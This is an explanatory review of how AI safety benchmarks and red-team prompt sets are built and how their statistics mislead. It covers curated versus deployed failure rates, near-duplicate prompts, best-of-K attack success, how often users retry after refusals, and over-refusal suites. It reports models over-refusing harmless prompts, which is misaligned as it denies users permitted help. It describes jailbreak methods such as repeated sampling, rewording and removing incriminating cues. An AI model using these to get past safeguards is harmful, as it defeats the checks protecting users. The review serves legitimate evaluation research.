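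That limit is more than six times the deployed rate of the original model, which failed on a quarter of the set. The perfect score is encouraging for wrapped prompts, but 50 borderline prompts are too few to rule out a modest failure rate in a stratum that makes up 3% of traffic. The limit also covers only the tested strata, so extending it to all traffic requires a further assumption about the other 96% of requests.

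OpenAI's extremism data show the same difficulty. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all scored 0.0% on the extremism items in Challenging Prompts. In production, Williams and colleagues measured 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 violations per 100,000 turns, respectively. These rates are low, but the 0.0% scores did not predict that GPT-5.4's rate would be several times higher than GPT-5.2's.

Kaur also tried to measure how much the two distributions differ by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful prompts, with 9,089 user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. This is weak evidence about failure rates, because a model may treat two very different texts alike. The comparison also covers only ordinary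 use. An attack benchmark could differ from ordinary queries and still resemble what real attackers send, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks for testing this.

### Which way the error runs

Subtracting one identity from the other gives the error that a reader makes by taking the curated rate for the deployed one:

curated rate − deployed rate = Σ (*q*ₖ − *p*ₖ) *f*ₖ

Let *w*ₖ = *q*ₖ ÷ *p*ₖ, so that a stratum with *w*ₖ = 10 is ten times as common in the curated set as in deployment. The error equals the covariance between *w* and the failure rate *f* across deployed requests. It is positive if the curated set over-represents requests on which the model tends to fail, and negative if it over-represents requests that tend to be easy.

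In many early studies of diagnostic tests, the covariance was negative because researchers recruited the patients the test was most likely to classify correctly. Red-team curators usually look for hard cases instead.

That choice makes the covariance positive. A proper comparison with a medical test's sensitivity, though, should include only harmful requests, not borderline ones. In the invented example, the model fails on 25.6% of harmful prompts in the curated set but only 3.1% of harmful requests in deployment, so its sensitivity is 74% on the curated set and 97% in use. The change in case mix therefore accounts for a factor of about eight in the total gap of nearly 870 times. Most of the rest comes from the base rate, because only about one deployed request in 190 is harmful. A reader who corrected only for the rarity of harmful requests would still greatly overestimate the danger.

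The same selection inflates the measured over-refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 20% of harmless requests that sound dangerous and 0.1% of other harmless requests. A test set containing only harmless requests that sound dangerous would give an over-refusal rate of 20%. If such requests were 1% of harmless traffic, the deployed rate would be about 0.3%. A model can therefore look both too permissive and too cautious on curated sets even if it rarely makes either error in deployment.

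The danger also differs from that in medicine, where an inflated accuracy figure may lead doctors to adopt a poor test. An inflated failure rate may lead a developer to make a reasonably safe model refuse more requests, which would annoy many ordinary users to prevent a few failures.

The red-team error tends to go in one direction but does not always, because how hard a prompt is depends on the model. Curators choose prompts that earlier models failed on, and a new model may have learned to handle those. The covariance could then be close to zero or negative. The extremism results fit this pattern, since the models never failed on the selected prompts but did fail in production.

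### Attackers who adapt, and harms that need only one success

The medical analogy is weakest when someone is trying to defeat the test. Attackers disguise their requests, and they also look for the stratum with the highest *f*ₖ and send more requests of that kind.

The shares in the identity therefore depend on the failure rates. Wrapped requests might make up only 0.02% of traffic because most attacks currently fail and most people give up. If one attack began to work reliably, its share would grow, and an average based on last month's traffic would be out of date. A persistent attacker can also try more than once. If each wrapped request had an independent 30% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

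Accounting for severity strengthens the objection. Yu and colleagues propose estimating expected harm as failure rate × prevalence × severity, which adds a severity weight, *s*ₖ, to each term of the identity. If a failure on a wrapped prompt did 100 times as much harm as any other failure, wrapped prompts would account for 96% of the harm in the invented example but only 21% of the failures. A curated set made up mostly of attacks would then match the distribution of harm better than a random sample of traffic would. For the most severe harms, such as help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people, a single success might do so much damage that the average failure rate would hardly matter.

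Severity is hard to quantify even for ordinary harms. In a worked example, Yu and colleagues estimated an expected liability of around $10,000 a year for copyright violations on a platform with 1,000 daily users. They used a typical award of about $32,000, but plausible values for American awards ranged from $345 to $2.9 million. They also had no figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they used the share of all jailbreak attempts instead. The estimate illustrates the method but should not be used to set a budget.

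Adaptation and severity are reasons for safety testing to look for the worst case, and that search needs no representative sample. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists finding worst-case behaviour among the purposes of red teaming. A red team looking for a dangerous failure should test wherever it expects to find one. Sampling ordinary traffic would be a poor substitute because, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

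Finding the worst failure and estimating how often failures happen are separate tasks, and success at one doesn't accomplish the other. Software engineers drew this distinction long before language models. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) separates debug testing, which looks for defects so that programmers can remove them, from operational testing, which measures how reliable the software already is. Operational testing requires random selection from the pattern of real use, which debug methods tend to ignore.

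A developer may still have to divide one budget between the two kinds of testing. In *Choosing a Testing Method to Deliver Reliability*, Frankl and colleagues compared how reliable each kind leaves the software for users once programmers have fixed every failure the tests found. Debug testing isn't necessarily better, because it may find many defects that users seldom encounter. In the invented example, eliminating every wrapped failure would remove 240 of the 243 curated failures but only 6 of the 28 in deployment. Whether that is the best use of the developer's time depends on how much worse those six are than the other 22.

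A successful attack shows that a failure is possible. Chouldechova and colleagues call this an "existence proof", which involves no measurement. A representative sample of requests lets evaluators estimate how often ordinary users will see a failure, as long as usage stays much the same, but it can't show what a determined attacker could achieve.

Developers often want to conclude from worst-case testing that no serious failure remains, which is much harder to support. That conclusion requires a red team at least as good at finding failures as the attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that results can depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attack they try and whether the model has access to tools. Two competent teams could therefore find different worst cases.

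Kaur weighs a red team's failure to break a model by comparing how often the same campaign would succeed against unsafe models and against safe ones. If it would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. If it would break 85% of safe ones instead, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.5. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, evaluators have to run the campaign on a model that they know has the dangerous ability, which Kaur says developers almost never report doing. A campaign also counts as a single trial, however many prompts it contains, because the attackers learn from each attempt.

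Even a careful worst-case argument needs some assumption about what real attackers will ask for. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for a hypothetical developer worried about novices using a model to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of harmful requests. Red-team members then try to get each one answered, and the developer records how many they manage as a function of the time they spend. The developer then combines these curves with estimates of how much time novices would be willing to put in, and how likely they would be to succeed with and without help, to calculate the expected harm that the released model would add.

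This procedure replaces the average over all traffic with a model of the attackers, which addresses much of the objection about adaptation. To be cautious, the developer uses red-team members who are more capable than the typical novice. But one stated premise is that these experts' requests are representative of what users seeking help with that kind of harm would send. The estimate therefore still depends on the mix of requests within the small dangerous part of traffic, though no longer on ordinary traffic. Clymer and colleagues also expect safeguards to become more or less effective as the pool of attackers grows, so their developer keeps red-teaming after release and restricts access if the estimated risk approaches a set limit.

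## Audits of how harmful prompts are chosen

The people who build a curated set choose the share of each kind of request in it. Some write seed prompts to match a list of forbidden uses. Others generate them with a language model, search logs of real conversations, or collect prompts on which an earlier model failed. Many sets combine these methods. Auditors who have read the prompts have found that some are harmless and many are near-duplicates.

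### Where seed prompts come from

AdvBench began as test material for an automated attack. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for a piece of text that would make a model comply with as many harmful instructions as possible. They used a language model to write the set's 520 instructions. They observed that most models with safety training won't produce such content when asked directly, so they could credit any success to the attack. They weren't trying to settle what a model should refuse.

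Mazeika and colleagues (2024) thought earlier evaluations lacked breadth and were hard to compare, so they assembled many more distinct requests for *HarmBench*. According to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026), HarmBench classifies these requests by subject, such as cybercrime or misinformation, and by form, such as a plain request or one with added context. Readers can't tell from this breadth how common each kind of harm is.

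*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses prompts from six categories of content that five companies' usage policies all forbid. About 70% of StrongREJECT's 313 prompts were new, and 10% came from AdvBench. Souly and colleagues kept a prompt only if the leading models refused it and someone with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. The one-hour rule makes responses easy to grade and the set safe to publish, but it also excludes requests for information that is hard to find, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

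*UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that work with both text and images, partly automated the choice of harmful prompts. Its developers used one model to generate requests in bulk, then prompted a model to pick exactly 20 in each subcategory. They told it to choose requests that "best represent the range of policy violations" and to favour general ones over those with names or dates. They used this selection as a reference for their own choices. Requests chosen this way can cover a policy well but still differ from what users send.

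Fixed quotas also give every category the same weight, whatever its share of real use. In the WildChat figures that Yu and colleagues used, requests for sexual content were about 120 times as common as those about self-harm. A set with equal numbers of each would overrepresent self-harm relative to sexual content by that factor.

Prompts from logs can also lose their natural proportions. *Chain of Risk* (2026) combines WildChat prompts with six other public sources, including HarmBench and StrongREJECT, then removes non-English prompts, very short and very long ones, and near-copies, leaving about 43,000 in its main pool. Removing near-copies stops a popular attack template from dominating the results, but it also removes the record of how often users sent similar requests, which makes logs useful for forecasting.

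Many researchers reuse existing sets of harmful prompts. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who build or evaluate red-team datasets, and ten had reused existing sets. Some had found little else available, while one wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. They usually inherited the original set's definition of harm, though they still made their own choices within it. One participant took mostly requests about illegal acts from AdvBench, judging fake news about celebrities to be less serious. Only four of the 22 had collected prompts from people's interactions with models.

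Because of this reuse, good results on several sets don't independently confirm one another. *JailbreakBench* (Chao et al., 2024) took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related set. The overlap can also affect prompts chosen to be unfamiliar. *Chain of Risk* reserves AdvBench for testing on new material, but its main pool includes StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, both of which borrowed from AdvBench.

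### "Harmful" prompts that break no rule

A set can also contain prompts that a model is right to answer. In *JailbreakRadar*, Chu and colleagues (2024) combined the usage policies of five companies into 16 categories and prepared ten forbidden questions for each. They took some questions from earlier sets and generated others with a model, and two people checked that every question violated the policy for its category. When the team put the 160 questions to eight models without any attack, the average success rate ranged from 31% for Llama 2 to 52% for Vicuna, a small open model.

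Chouldechova and colleagues suspected that these high rates were due to the questions rather than the models. One question in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult content creators manage their online presence. Answering either one would not violate the companies' policies under any reasonable reading.

They then compared the ten questions in the political category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many of the questions asked whether the model could do a task, such as writing campaign emails, but didn't give enough detail to do it. In the sample responses that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 responded to one of the harmless questions by asking for more information. It refused the only clear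 violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages.

Suppose a model followed the policy perfectly and the judge counted every real answer as a successful attack. The model would refuse the one clear violation and answer the two harmless questions. Its attack success rate for the category would be from 20% to 90%, depending on how many of the seven borderline questions it answered. Chu and colleagues measured an average of 86% across their eight models, so a model could get a similar score without ever clearly breaking the policy.

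A more accurate judge would not have fixed this. The machine judge agreed with human labels on about 95% of 640 responses, but both measured whether a response gave the user what they requested, not whether it broke a rule.

The faulty questions also distort comparisons between categories. Without an attack, the average success rate was 6% for hate and harassment and 94% for questions about disclosing the use of AI. Six categories with rates of 78% or more accounted for about three-quarters of all successes. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a model a beginner's test on one subject and a graduate-level test on another. They reviewed individual questions only in the political category, so their review doesn't show how many of the other 150 questions are harmless.

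Souly and colleagues had already found similar faults in other prompt sets. One set included a question about getting high from marijuana edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed. Another included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which a model presumably doesn't have. Answering a harmless prompt makes a model look less safe, while a prompt that no model can answer makes every model look safer, at least if the judge requires correct information.

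### How far the prompts are from real requests

Kaur compared prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench with users' queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found that the benchmark prompts were more similar to one another than to the queries. On a measure that counts shared words and gives more weight to rare ones, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the queries. On a measure that uses a neural network to compare meaning, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

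Part of this gap is unsurprising, because prompts about any single subject will resemble each other more than they resemble general traffic. A set of cooking questions would probably show a similar gap. Kaur also measured the distance between collections and found that AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the users' queries. Switching from one benchmark to the other may therefore change the mix of prompts considerably without bringing it closer to ordinary use.

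Kaur's figures don't cover real attackers' traffic, but Golchin and Wetter (2026) argue in *Intent Laundering* that the benchmarks are also unlike real attacks. Both sets are full of openly incriminating phrases, such as "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught", which someone trying to get past a safety filter has good reason to avoid. Golchin and Wetter also found that models complied far more often when they reworded the requests to remove such cues.

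Golchin and Wetter's argument is convincing for skilled attackers but less so for everyone else who sends harmful requests. Someone who is angry or careless may ask bluntly. Golchin and Wetter inferred what real attacks look like from earlier security research, and they counted words only in the benchmarks. The benchmarks' blunt wording is good evidence that a low attack success rate on AdvBench won't carry over to disguised requests, but it doesn't show what share of real harmful requests are disguised.

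### Near-copies and the effective sample size

Golchin and Wetter also looked for near-copies within each set. More than 45% of AdvBench's prompts were almost identical to at least one other, with a similarity of 0.95 or above. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of its prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% of its prompts having a near-copy at the 0.85 threshold, compared with 3.5% of the mathematics problems.

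Repeating a request in a prompt set gives it extra weight. Souly and colleagues found that 24 AdvBench prompts, nearly 5% of the set, ask for instructions to make a bomb. Training a model to refuse that one request could lower its attack success rate on AdvBench by almost five percentage points.

Repetition also makes the result less certain than the number of prompts suggests. If a model refuses one request for bomb-making instructions, it will probably refuse the next, so the second prompt adds little information. Statisticians account for this with the design effect:

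design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a cluster of similar ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. When *ρ* is 0, prompts in the same cluster are no more likely to share a result than any others, and when it is 1, they always succeed or fail together. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent prompts that would estimate the failure rate with the same precision. In Kaur's example, clusters of 25 prompts with a correlation of 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give an effective sample size of about 290.

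Golchin and Wetter treated AdvBench prompts with a similarity above 0.9 as copies, which reduced the set from 520 prompts to 207. If copies always produced the same result, the full set would give no more information than 207 independent prompts. Passing all 520 would then establish, with 95% confidence, that a model's failure rate on such prompts was below about 1.4%, compared with 0.57% if all 520 were treated as independent.

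Attack templates create much larger clusters. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) applied six attack templates to each of AdvBench's 520 prompts, producing 3,120 test items in six clusters of 520. If the correlation within a template were only 0.1, the design effect would be about 53, and the 3,120 items would provide as much information as about 59 independent ones. With a measured success rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points instead of 1.4.

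More seed prompts would hardly help, because with six templates and a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size can't exceed 60 however many prompts the tester puts into each template. This limit applies to claims about jailbreak templates in general, of which the six are a small sample. If the tester only wants to know how well those six work, the differences between them don't add uncertainty, and the relevant clusters are the six versions of each seed prompt.

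Responses sampled from the same prompt also form clusters. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, for which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total. Anthropic reported that on four prompts the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, but the share of such responses could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one, to 1.2%, if each produced five. A user receives one response at a time, so the share of responses would have been more useful for forecasting.

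### Keeping the prompts that failed

For Challenging Prompts, OpenAI selected prompts on which a model had already failed. This method finds difficult prompts, but it also picks up some on which the model failed by chance. Models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a bad response once and an acceptable one the next time. One of the four Claude 2 prompts, for example, disrupted the model in only about half of its sampled responses.

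In an invented example, a developer has 10,000 prompts. The model fails 2% of the time on 9,000 of them and 40% of the time on the other 1,000. The developer runs each prompt once, keeps the ones the model failed on, and runs the same model on those again.

| | Prompts in pool | Failure rate | Expected failures, all kept | Expected failures on rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier prompts | 9,000 | 2% | 180 | 3.6 |
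| Harder prompts | 1,000 | 40% | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5.8% | 580 | 163.6 |

The model failed on all 580 kept prompts the first time but fails on only 28% of them the second time, even though it has not improved. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It also happens when doctors select patients for a very high blood pressure reading, since the next reading is usually lower even without treatment. A developer who tested an updated model on the 580 prompts and compared its failure rate with the original 100% could mistake this drop for progress.

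The 28% rerun rate doesn't match the pool's 5.8% rate either, because harder prompts make up a tenth of the pool but more than two-thirds of the kept set. If the developer kept only prompts that failed twice in a row, 98% of them would be harder ones, and the failure rate on the next run would be about 39%. In general, the expected rate on the first rerun is the average of *f*² divided by the average of *f*, where *f* is each prompt's failure rate. This equals the pool's rate only if all prompts are equally hard, and it reaches 100% only if every prompt either always fails or never does.

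Rerunning the old model removes the false improvement, but the comparison may still be unfair. Suppose a second model also fails on 5.8% of the pool, but its weaknesses are unrelated to the first model's. It would fail on about 5.8% of the kept prompts, while the first model would fail on 28%. The second model would look almost five times as safe, although both fail equally often on the pool. Choosing prompts on which a third model had failed would be fairer, provided that model's weaknesses were equally similar to those of the two models being compared.

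The developer can calculate the pool's failure rate by recording how many prompts were screened to find the failures. In the example, 580 failures out of 10,000 prompts is 5.8%. That figure would predict the failure rate in deployment only if the pool were a fair sample of deployed requests. Without the number screened, the developer can't tell from the kept prompts whether failures were common or rare.

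Keeping only prompts that models refuse has the opposite effect. In the invented pool, 9,420 prompts would pass the first time, giving a failure rate of zero, but about 4.4% of them would fail on a rerun. Souly and colleagues used this kind of rule to build StrongREJECT. A few later failures on such a set, even without an attack, don't necessarily mean a model has become less safe.

### Wider reviews of benchmarks

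Poor sampling is common in AI benchmarks generally. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles about language-model benchmarks, selected from more than 46,000. They found that 27% of the benchmarks used convenience sampling, taking whatever items were easily available, and only 17% used random or stratified sampling. Nearly half included synthetic examples. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation.

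Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found related weaknesses. They found that 81% tested only risks that the developers had defined in advance, and 89% used a fixed dataset. About two-thirds relied on single exchanges, so they would miss a user who reveals a harmful purpose gradually. Only 34% stated which risks they covered. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative, but small errors would not change the overall pattern.

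Refusal benchmarks that measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order, even if their prompts differ. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. After excluding eight benchmarks with technical problems or too little difference between models, they calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. Agreement was fairly consistent among benchmarks of the same ability, such as reasoning, but varied widely among refusal benchmarks. Some pairs of refusal benchmarks barely agreed or ranked models in partly opposite orders.

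Benchmark format explained part of the disagreement. For reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings better than a shared subject did. For instance, one multiple-choice refusal benchmark produced rankings closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal benchmarks with written answers. This fits Khan and Hadfield-Menell's earlier finding that changing the scoring method affected measured rates more than changing the prompts did.

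Desai and colleagues warn that the weak agreement does not prove the benchmarks are badly made. A model can be strict about weapons and lax about harassment, so refusal may not be a single trait. Two well-made benchmarks could then disagree because they contain different proportions of prompts on each topic.

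## Experiments on attack strength and number of attempts

Even on a fixed set of prompts, a red-team success rate depends on how hard the testers try. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on Vicuna with the same 50 AdvBench requests. As scored by one of their judge models, success rates ranged from 6% to 100%, compared with 24% for the unaltered requests. Some attacks got one response per request and others up to 25, so the range reflects differences in effort as well as method.

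Changing the effort can also change which attack looks stronger. One attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response per request, while another succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed both attacks five responses per request, the first attack's rate rose to 66% and the second's fell to 16%. They also cut the second attack from five searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

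### The best-of-K formula

The one-shot success rate is the share of requests that succeed on a single try. The best-of-*K* rate is the share that succeed on at least one of *K* tries. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the others. One try then fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *K* fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᴷ, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

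If *p* is 1%, the chance is 60% over 90 tries and 98% over 392.

### A published comparison of 392 tries with one

Chouldechova and colleagues found that a well-known study had compared the two kinds of rate as if they were the same. Its researchers reported success rates of 0.89 for their own attack and 0.31 for an established one, both on a version of Llama 2, a model from 2023. For their own attack, they drew eight responses under each of 49 model settings, had a scoring model pick the most promising of the 392, and judged that one. For the established attack, they improved each prompt over 500 steps but judged only one response to the final version.

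The 0.89 is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. They suggest it would have been fairer to judge responses to 392 of the 500 prompts the established attack produced along the way. The newer attack might still have done better, but we can't tell from the published figures.

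They also checked whether the model settings mattered, drawing 49 responses to each of 100 harmful prompts under every setting. One setting, temperature, controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature. Most of the attack's apparent strength came from drawing many varied responses and counting the best one.

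Repeating a question can be enough to get a model to answer it, without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues put the 160 unaltered JailbreakRadar questions to the smallest Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The original JailbreakRadar study reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the most successful of its 17 attacks, which used about 50 tries per question. The judges weren't identical, so the gap between 83% and 88% is uncertain. The 83% also overstates the danger, because some of the questions break no rule and the temperature was twice the highest used in the study that reported 0.89.

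Nguyen and colleagues repeated requests under more ordinary conditions, using the default temperature of Ollama, a program for running models. The same small Llama 2 model answered none of the 50 AdvBench requests on the first try, but answered half of them at least once in 100 tries. In an informal manual review, the share was 42%. With 50 requests tried 100 times each, as few as 25 answers in 5,000 tries could produce the 50% figure. A best-of-100 rate of 50% is therefore compatible with a one-shot rate of 0.5%.

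### When some requests are easier than others

The formula applies to one request at a time, so applying it to an average over many requests can mislead. Suppose model A has a 1% chance of failing on each try, whatever the request, while model B always fails on one request in 100 and never on the others. Both have an average one-shot failure rate of 1%. After 392 tries per request, A has failed at least once on about 98% of requests and B on 1%.

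To get the best-of-*K* rate for a whole set of requests, testers must apply the formula to each request and then average the results. Putting the average *p* into the formula gives too high a rate whenever *p* differs between requests. These differences also explain the temperature result. Raising the temperature barely changed Llama 2's average one-shot rate, but it gave many prompts that had almost never worked a small chance of working on each try, which added up over 49 tries.

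Real attack prompts vary widely in how reliably they work. In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) ran 384 prompts 50 times each against an application built on GPT-4o. Many prompts almost never worked, while a smaller group worked often. Running each prompt once would have estimated the average success rate correctly but hidden this split.

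Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, found that one attack on GPT-4.1 mini trailed another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. To predict such changes, they assumed that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist after *N* tries can then be predicted from the share that resist after a smaller number, *n*:

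share resisting after *N* = share resisting after *n* × (*n* ÷ *N*)^α

Here α, which is unrelated to the failure rate α defined earlier, is small when many requests have almost no chance of succeeding. If half the requests resist 100 tries and α is 0.4, about 20% will resist 1,000 tries. If every request had the same chance of succeeding, only 0.1% would. In tests, Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict the 1,000-try rate with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They warn that α may change with the mix of requests, so a curve fitted to a curated set may not hold for the requests that real attackers send.

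### Ten thousand replies to each request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent the 313 StrongREJECT requests to five models with no attack applied. They first generated one deterministic reply to each request, for which the model always chose its most likely next word, and then 10,000 replies per request with ordinary randomness.

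| Model | Requests failed with one deterministic reply | Requests failed at least once in 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models depended on the number of replies. Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more once Angell and colleagues had drawn over 1,000 replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B was therefore the better of the two when someone asked a few hundred times, but not when someone asked thousands of times.

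The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one reply judged harmful in 10,000 tries, not the share of replies that were harmful. A request with a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful reply has a 63% chance of producing at least one in that many tries, so many of the requests counted in the last column may very rarely produce one on a single try. A judge that wrongly flagged one acceptable reply in 10,000 would also mark 63% of requests as failures, even if no reply were harmful. But the same judge marked only 18% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain little of the 74% unless they were much more common on Llama's replies. All five models are small and open, and their rates may not apply to current commercial models.

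The formula also assumes that *p* stays fixed, but it probably doesn't when people reword their requests. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings of 309 of the requests, then estimated the chance of a harmful reply to each with importance sampling, a method for measuring rare events. The chance often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's chance of replying harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. Someone who rephrases a request after a refusal may have a very different chance of getting a harmful reply than someone who repeats it.

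### Replies, conversations, users and attackers

A failure rate can be measured per reply, conversation, user or determined attacker, depending on the question. OpenAI's production rates are per reply. Each retry counts as another reply, so these rates need no best-of-*K* adjustment to show how often failures occur in ordinary traffic. A provider can use a per-reply rate to predict its total number of failures. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a service that receives a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, will produce one harmful reply a day on average. About 37% of days would pass without one.

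Per-conversation rates are higher than per-reply rates because a conversation can contain several replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) reports an average of 2.54 turns per conversation in WildChat. If ChatGPT's conversations were equally long, GPT-5.1's 38 hate violations per 100,000 replies would affect at most 97 conversations per 100,000, and fewer if some contained several violations.

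Testing only a chatbot's first reply can also miss failures later in the conversation. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide thoughts?* (2026) tested chatbots with scripted users who declined advice to seek outside help up to ten times. In 1,852 of 2,550 conversations (73%), a reply after the first one omitted that advice.

To work out a rate per user, evaluators need to know how often people try again after a refusal. The best public data come from *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026), a study of conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. In the 13 combinations of model and dataset that Kireyev could measure most precisely, models refused about 22,200 opening requests. Users sent another message in the same conversation after only 3,046 of these refusals (14%).

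Of the 2,651 follow-up messages that contained text, a judge model classified 58% as retrying or rephrasing the request and another 20% as escalating with jailbreak-style tactics. About 9% of refusals therefore led to a written retry. The remaining 395 messages were empty, and sending an empty message can make the model reply again. Counting all of those as retries raises the share of refusals followed by a retry to 11%.

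These figures don't count retries in a new conversation, which seem to be common. Kireyev matched refused requests with nearly identical ones that the same model had answered. In the three largest datasets, both requests came from the same internet address in 77% to 84% of pairs. One prompt appeared word for word in ten separate conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which refused it nine times and answered it once. The success rate per conversation is 10%, but if one person sent all ten, that person got an answer.

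The users Kireyev studied may also be unusual, since both datasets come from research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the analysis covers only English prompts that a moderation tool had rated as at least slightly risky. Some of the refused requests were probably harmless, so a retry isn't necessarily an attack. Even so, judging by these data, most people probably don't try hundreds of times after a refusal.

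An invented example shows how much the choice of unit can matter. Suppose 1,000 people each want an answer to a harmful request, and every reply has an independent 2% chance of giving it. 890 of them give up after one refusal, 100 after two, and ten after 100. Everyone stops once they succeed.

| Group | People | Expected number who succeed | Success rate per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 890 | 17.8 | 2% |
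| Up to two tries | 100 | 4.0 | 4% |
| Up to 100 tries | 10 | 8.7 | 87% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 30.4 | 3% |

The model sends about 1,520 replies, and 2% of them are failures. The per-person rate is only slightly higher, at 3%, because most people give up quickly. But nearly all of the ten persistent people succeed, and they account for 29% of the successes though they are only 1% of the people. A one-shot test would describe the first group well, and a best-of-100 test would describe the third group.

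Nguyen and colleagues recommend publishing success rates at several attempt budgets, along with the rates for unaltered requests at the same budgets. Readers could then look up the budget that matches the people they are worried about. A single best-of-392 figure can't be converted into a one-shot rate, because the same figure could come from many requests that rarely succeed or from fewer that succeed almost every time.

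## Over-refusal in test suites and in production

In August 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer suite. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran both suites with the same settings and two judge models, so the gap comes almost entirely from the prompts. An over-refusal rate, like an attack success rate, depends on who chose the requests and why.

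### How builders find prompts that models refuse

The simplest way to test for over-refusal is to write harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest contains handwritten prompts in ten categories, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). OR-Bench contains 80,000 such prompts written by a language model. Models answer most of these, so OR-Bench also has a harder subset, OR-Bench-Hard, with about 1,300 prompts that several models had refused.

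*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested for refusals while generating its prompts. One model wrote a prompt that seemed dangerous but wasn't, and a second judged whether it was really unsafe. The researchers then gave the prompt to a pool of models and kept it only if at least one refused. Another model then checked that the prompt was harmless. When a prompt failed, the first model tried again with feedback, and over several rounds it got better at writing harmless prompts that looked harmful.

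Zhang and colleagues found that the same group of models refused, on average, 6.2% of prompts in OR-Bench, 12.1% in XSTest and 40.5% in FalseReject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, refused more than half of FalseReject's test prompts. As with Challenging Prompts, the high refusal rates on FalseReject partly reflect how its builders chose the items.

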